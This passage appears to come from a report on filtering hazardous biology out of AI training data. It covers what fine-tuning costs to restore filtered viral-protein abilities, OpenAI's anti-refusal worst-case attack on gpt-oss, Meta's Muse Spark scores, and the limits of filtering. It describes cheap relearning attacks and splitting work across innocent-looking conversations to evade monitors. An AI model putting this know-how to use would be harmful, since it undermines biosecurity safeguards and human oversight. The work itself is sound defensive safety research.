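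The loss was spread much less evenly across virus families. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the total gap-filling loss in the 3-billion-parameter model, counting only families with enough test sequences. They were also the only family with a clear loss in mutation prediction at that size. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, and a filter can only take away what a model would otherwise have learned. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to protection for any other particular family. Maiwald and colleagues also caution that none of these scores measures the ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet links the scores to that ability for this kind of model.

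### What it cost to restore

The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. They counted an ability as recovered when the model matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows their estimates of the necessary computation, converted to dollars at the study's rate of $4 per hour for an H100, a chip widely used to train AI models. Most entries are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. The gap-filling figures are for unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, two groups that took more fine-tuning than several others.

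| Model size (parameters) | Cost to restore gap-filling | Cost to restore mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1.00–1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The attack slightly worsened gap-filling on non-viral proteins. In the 650-million-parameter model, this loss was less than a tenth of the performance gap the attack closed on viral proteins, so it would matter little to an attacker.

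Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need less data, since larger models usually learn more from each example. The larger models did improve faster per step of fine-tuning, but they also had more to regain, which outweighed this. The researchers conclude that larger models need more data as well as more computation. Their results support this clearly up to 650 million parameters. Between 650 million and 3 billion, the computation needed rose three- to sixfold, but each token also took 4.1 times as much computation to process. That may account for the whole increase, with no change in the amount of data.

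Each model had only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain. They probably overestimate the cost to a skilled attacker, because the only attack tested was ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Editing the weights directly might be cheaper, and so might giving a model related sequences while it runs, if its design allows this. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, reaches a similar conclusion about relying on filtering alone.

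### Did filtering really do worse than in language models?

In dollar terms, the verdict of "not durable" is compatible with Deep Ignorance, where filtered language models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run of that attack would cost about $50, less than restoring their own largest model. The protein model also needed a larger share of its pretraining tokens to recover, between 0.25% and 0.4%, compared with about 0.03% for the one language model known to have caught up fully.

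Much of the disagreement comes from how each team judged filtering. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with safeguards added after training, which fail much sooner. The protein study tested no other safeguard and measured what an attacker would have to pay to undo filtering. Filtering could therefore be the best available method and still be inadequate because undoing it costs too little.

The protein models recovered more completely, however. On average, they regained all the gap-filling and mutation-prediction ability they had lost, at every size, while the language models' average score stayed below the unfiltered model's. The study did not test why, but three explanations seem possible.

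One possible explanation is that the protein models had smaller training runs. At the study's prices, pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model would have cost roughly $19,000, so an attack that uses a fraction of a percent of that budget is bound to be cheap. The smaller runs help explain the low price, although undoing the filter in a language model more than twice as large cost no more. They do not explain why the recovery was complete.

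Protein models may also have narrower skills than language models. Fine-tuning on viral proteins gives a protein model direct practice at filling gaps in them, the same task used to test it, whereas a filtered language model has to relearn virology fact by fact before it can answer questions. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that biological models still struggle with cases unlike their training data, particularly the effects of viral mutations. This suggests that their abilities depend closely on the examples they have seen, and that supplying the missing examples would restore most of what a filter removed. But direct practice can't be the whole explanation, because the attack never trained the models to rank mutations, and that ability returned for less money than gap-filling did.

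The third possibility is that the attacker had better data. The protein attack used the same sequences that the filter had removed, which were already collected and labelled. For language models, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that collecting suitable text could cost tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the $50 for computing. If the estimate is right, the largest difference between the two cases is the cost of obtaining the data, which neither experiment measured.

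### When the attacker lacks the data

The $80 covers only computing. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing sequences, and consider this omission reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant data are public. Where the data aren't public, filtering could stay effective for much longer, because fine-tuning can't restore the capability without data to train on.

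Two results suggest that restricting data could work, but only for the viral families the restriction covers. When the researchers removed only some families from pretraining, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families. It had evidently learned each family mostly from that family's own proteins, so an attacker who couldn't obtain data on a family would struggle to restore gap-filling for it by training on others. In another test, the researchers left retroviruses out of the fine-tuning data, and the models recovered on the remaining viruses at about the same cost.

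Mutation prediction was harder to protect in this way. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which any of the filters would have allowed. Its correlation for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a second set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed well ahead, so the filter still made a difference, but an attacker could recover part of the ability without any viral data.

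Nobody can recall sequences that are already public, so data restrictions can only cover new data. Another option is to restrict access to the models themselves, but this may become less effective because a coding agent might be able to rebuild a withheld model from its published description. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, a test of this ability, and notes that agents will probably get better at it.

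### A rising cost and a sufficient one

Restoring gap-filling in the 3-billion-parameter model cost $79, which would deter few people, since almost anyone who can fine-tune a model can afford it. The cost did rise faster than model size. Between 35 million and 3 billion parameters, it grew at least 350-fold, while the models grew about 86-fold.

Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of undoing a filter could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The largest biological training runs in Epoch AI's survey used about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, some 170 times as many as the 3-billion-parameter model. As a rough extrapolation, if undoing a filter took the same share of pretraining compute as it did in that model, it would cost up to about $14,000. That would discourage a hobbyist, but not a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group. Two or three model sizes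 are too few to tell whether the share will keep rising or start to fall.

An attacker who has all the training data and the skill to use it could also train an unfiltered model from scratch. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this would cost about $19,000, the same as the original. However well a filter works, it cannot make the ability cost such an attacker more than training an unfiltered model would, and for small models that cost is low.

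An attacker can also choose which model to attack. In this study the largest models were still the best at viral mutations, so an attacker has some reason to pay more. But if performance levels off or declines beyond a certain size, as Hou and colleagues found for protein fitness, a medium-sized model would work just as well, and the higher cost of attacking the largest one would offer very little protection.

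A filter that costs about $80 to undo still has some value. Anyone who downloads the model and uses it unchanged gets the weaker version, which is almost as useful for non-viral research. That may be enough to prevent accidental or casual misuse. But it is poor support for a safety case based on the model being incapable of harmful tasks, because the developer would have to assume that nobody with the relevant data will spend a day fine-tuning it.

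## Removal in the largest models: gpt-oss and what size adds

No published filtering experiment on language models of a stated size has gone much beyond 7 billion parameters, so evidence about larger models has to come from what developers report about their own releases. The most detailed case is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as possible. The fine-tuned model stayed below the company's danger threshold, but the study doesn't show whether the filter contributed.

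### An attack with a budget of millions

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters. Each layer contains 128 alternative blocks, called experts, and uses four of them for each token, so about 5.1 billion parameters are active at a time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 GPU-hours for one *Deep Ignorance* model.

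For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's pretraining filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards. The company gives no figures for how much text the filter removed or how many hazardous documents it missed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

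They then simulated an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to zero without losing its general ability. For biology, they also trained the model to search the web while it worked. The training questions included the WMDP biology and chemistry sets, and laboratory protocols into which o3, a closed OpenAI model, had inserted errors for the model to find.

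The fine-tuned model answered written questions about biological threats well, but it was worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and trailed it on the other three. The two models scored about the same on average on four external tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach High either.

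METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2025). OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's most urgent recommendations, for instance by adding the faulty protocols to the training data. But METR objected that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High, so outsiders can't judge how close the fine-tuned model came.

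The study is a serious attempt at an inability argument that covers fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues note that other recent open-weight releases reported how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, which reveals little about what an attacker could modify it to do. However, their argument depends on the model's overall level of ability, so it would apply equally to an unfiltered model that was no better at biology.

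### Why the study doesn't isolate the filter

Training gpt-oss again without the filter would measure the filter's effect directly, but OpenAI has published no such comparison. The nearest substitute is o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general tests, whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training and expected it to do better at biology than gpt-oss. It didn't, and they concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect.

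That comparison concerns the halving, not the CBRN filter. Halving is also a mild cut compared with the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, which caught 98% of the hazardous documents in its test set. Wallace and colleagues suggest the result may be reassuring, because attackers might not quickly gain much from further pretraining on biology. This may be true of ordinary biology, which gpt-oss had already been trained on in quantity. It is less convincing for the documents the filter removed, because the model may have had no other source for their contents.

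OpenAI has those documents and could settle the question by running a relearning attack with them. Wallace and colleagues mention that adding them back might produce further gains, but they didn't try it. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. Their attack therefore mostly bypassed the filter, and its modest success is little evidence of how much fine-tuning would undo the filter.

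### Later releases

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, open-weight models built on gpt-oss that classify content against a policy the user supplies. The release adds no evidence about filtering.

OpenAI's closed models have since passed the threshold that gpt-oss stayed below. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. The argument OpenAI made for releasing gpt-oss couldn't justify an open release of a comparable model. Wallace and colleagues expected even small open models to face this problem eventually. They suggested methods that stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks, and cited TAR as an example, although Qi and colleagues had already undone its protection.

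Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in 2026 and did not disclose the model's size or training data, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Meta describes its protections as starting with "filtering the data the model learns from". Yet a version of Muse Spark trained to be helpful without the usual refusals scored 88.4% on the WMDP biology questions, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Llama 4 Maverick, an older open-weight Meta model, scored 85.9%. Either the filter left in most of what WMDP covers, or the model learned it some other way.

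Meta may have aimed its filter only at more hazardous material than WMDP contains. Its harder tests give some idea of what knowledge remained after filtering. The company and its consultants wrote 16 tasks based on obstacles a biological attacker would face, and ran them without search or other tools. Muse Spark's answers were rated at least "possibly enabling" on eight tasks, compared with nine for an unnamed open-weight model. Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. It then describes safeguards consisting of refusals, monitoring and measures against persistent misuse, and the published tests of them measure refusals. Meta gave the next version the same risk rating in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

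The unnamed model's score also matters to anyone who filters an open-weight release, because an attacker can choose among all available models. Removing a capability from one model achieves little while an equally capable model still has it.

Anthropic has published experiments with filtering, SGTM and GRAM, but it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models. None of these companies has published a measurement of how much fine-tuning it takes to restore a removed capability in a model it sells or gives away.

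### What removal would cost

Computing costs probably don't explain this. As an illustration, take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. A classifier that labels the same text only has to make predictions. With 224 million parameters, its share of the training cost is

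(2 × 224 million) / (6 × 100 billion) ≈ 0.075%

The token classifier that Rathi and Radford used combines two networks of that size, which doubles the figure to 0.15%. For gpt-oss-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, the same classifier would add about 3%. These figures are underestimates because a developer also has to label the text it discards. Filtering can also take a much larger share of GPU time than of operations, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*.

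Distilling an unlearned model takes far more computation. UNDO at its strongest setting takes about 80–107% as much as retraining, counting six operations per parameter for the student and two for a teacher of equal size. At $4 per H100-hour, the rate in the protein study, pretraining gpt-oss-120b cost about $8.4 million. UNDO would add roughly $7 million to $9 million if its computation grew in proportion to pretraining, which nobody has tested.

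Accuracy is a harder problem than cost. Suppose 0.1% of the 15 trillion tokens, or 15 billion, are unwanted and a filter catches 95% of them. The model still trains on 750 million unwanted tokens, about four times as many as it took for one attacked *Deep Ignorance* model to match its unfiltered counterpart. A filter that caught 99% would leave 150 million.

The comparison makes the leak look worse than it is, because the attacker's text was concentrated at the end of training, while the leaked text would be spread over the whole run and make up one token in 20,000. An unfiltered model would also have trained on 20 times as much of this kind of text.

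### Does the leaked share matter, or the amount?

If what matters is the share of training data that covers the topic, a filter that catches 95% of it should work well at any model size. Under Marosi and Antal's formula, a model that would have answered 90% of questions correctly would answer about a third correctly with 5% of the examples left and little help from other text. But if the absolute amount matters, as it did in the data-poisoning experiments, 750 million tokens may be enough to teach the capability.

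Filtering experiments so far favour the share, because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models kept widening as models grew. But the largest models compared, Roland and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter ones, were trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter. The model in the illustration has 150 tokens per active parameter, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on "trillions" of tokens, which means at least several hundred per active parameter. At the same miss rate, such a model trains on many more leaked passages per active parameter, and on more repetitions of the same facts. No published experiment tests whether the gap still widens under those conditions.

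The share of text missed is also a poor guide if the filter's errors are concentrated in one subtopic, because 750 million tokens would be enough to teach a model that subtopic thoroughly.

### Reasoning back to what is missing

Even without leaked text, a capable model might be able to work out the missing knowledge from the rest of its training data. The best evidence for this comes from the chess models that inferred some of the rules of check. No published experiment has tested whether a large reasoning model can reconstruct a scientific subject that was filtered out.

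Some of OpenAI's results bear on the question indirectly. Users can set how long gpt-oss reasons before it answers, and OpenAI reports scores at each setting. These are the figures for gpt-oss-120b without tools:

| Test | Short reasoning | Long reasoning | Share of errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 56.3% | 95.8% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 67.1% | 80.1% | 40% |
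| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 85.9% | 90.0% | 29% |

Longer reasoning eliminated most of the errors in mathematics, where a model can derive an answer from a few rules. It helped much less on tests that depend more on knowing facts. Some of the remaining MMLU errors may come from faulty questions. Wallace and colleagues also had several copies of the model answer the same biology question and took the most common answer, but this didn't improve scores on their tests of practical laboratory knowledge.

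These results suggest that extra thinking is a weak substitute for missing facts in models of that generation. This makes sense in virology, where many facts come from experiments and could have turned out otherwise. A model can reason about which mutations are likely to matter, but it may need laboratory results to learn which ones do. Stronger models could narrow the possibilities further, and agents with access to a laboratory could run the experiments.

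Even if models learn to re-derive whatever they lack, removal would still make an attacker's task harder. Roland and colleagues argue that a model without virology knowledge might have to process millions of tokens for each attempt, while an ordinary model could answer at once. Like Rathi and Radford, they also argue that the developer of a closed model could detect such attempts through monitoring.

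This argument is sensible, but no experiment yet supports it. It requires a monitor that can recognise a dangerous line of thought from its intermediate steps, and an attacker could split the work across many innocent-looking conversations. Meta describes systems that assess long-term patterns of user activity, which might catch some of this, but it withholds the details to keep the systems effective. Someone running an open-weight model at home still needs the extra computation but has no monitor to evade.

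### Search, and later training

For most users, looking something up is easier than deriving it. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. OpenAI trains gpt-oss to search the web and open pages, so the model can find such information itself. Browsing improved results in the worst-case study, which is evidence that this access matters in large models, at least for biology.

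Browsing hardly helped in cybersecurity. Even after training with the browsing tool, the model didn't try to use it on 74% of the hacking challenges, and it found information that helped it make progress on only 4%. Search is most useful when a model lacks information, but that was mostly not the problem on these challenges.

Removed knowledge can also return during later training that isn't an attack. After pretraining, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on problems in mathematics, coding, science and other fields. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning for benign scientific skills could also increase dangerous ones. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the new weights for others to develop further. OpenAI's threat model excluded that case, so METR did not assess it.

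Ordinary training probably restores more of a removed capability when its data is closer to the removed subject. Training on Wikipedia text restored nothing in *Deep Ignorance*, whereas training on non-viral mutations restored part of the protein models' viral ability. No published test covers the full sequence of training that turns a large filtered model into a commercial assistant. A developer could run one by measuring the removed capability after each stage and comparing the results with those of an unfiltered model.

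### Who labels the data for the strongest model?

Filtering experiments usually identify dangerous data with a model more capable than the one being trained. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, used Llama 3.3 70B to help filter data for models a tenth of its size. A developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use for this.

For many subjects this may not matter much. A labeller can recognise a virology paper without being able to do virology, and Rathi and Radford's token classifier became more accurate than the tiny model that supplied its labels. OpenAI reused the GPT-4o filter for a newer model but published no error rates, so the reuse isn't evidence that an older filter works for a newer model.

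Labelling is harder when a passage is dangerous for reasons the labeller doesn't understand, for example when it describes a harmless-looking method that a stronger model could combine with others. Asking human experts doesn't fully solve this. Meta found that specialists disagreed about how to design and score its tasks on weapons, and it left one part of the scoring out of its results because the specialists couldn't agree on which mistakes would make an attack fail. If experts disagree about whether a finished answer would help an attacker, they will probably also disagree about which of a billion documents to keep out of a model's training data.

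GRAM and SGTM reduce the dependence on complete labels, but the developer still needs to have recognised the subject in the first place.

### Capabilities that share their parts with useful ones

Anthropic warns that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering, GRAM nor any other method can separate them cleanly. Cybersecurity is the clearest example. When gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, Wallace and colleagues found that the cause was usually a general weakness. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints or abandoned a promising approach too soon. Developers work hard to correct these faults because they also hurt its performance on ordinary programming.

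A comparison of two models also suggests that models with apparently similar knowledge can differ greatly in what they can do. Meta reports that Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, 89.8% and 90.1%. On Cybench, a set of practical hacking challenges, Muse Spark solved 65.4% and Claude 93.0%, though Anthropic had left out three of the 40 challenges.

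The update to Muse Spark three months later gives another comparison. These scores come from Meta:

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology questions | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Biological design tasks with software tools | 39.2 | 55.2 |
| Cybench hacking challenges | 65.4% | 92.9% |

Practical performance rose sharply while the biology knowledge score barely changed. WMDP may be too easy to measure further learning at this level, and Meta may have added training specific to biology or hacking. Even so, the results fit the failures in gpt-oss, where lack of subject knowledge was not the main obstacle.

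Removing facts can still stop an attack that depends on them, which is probably more often the case in biology than in hacking. But removing facts can't take away planning, persistence and skill with tools, which the developer wants the model to keep. The closest thing to a skill that the team removed in GRAM's main experiments was Lisp, a rare programming language, and this left the ability to program intact.
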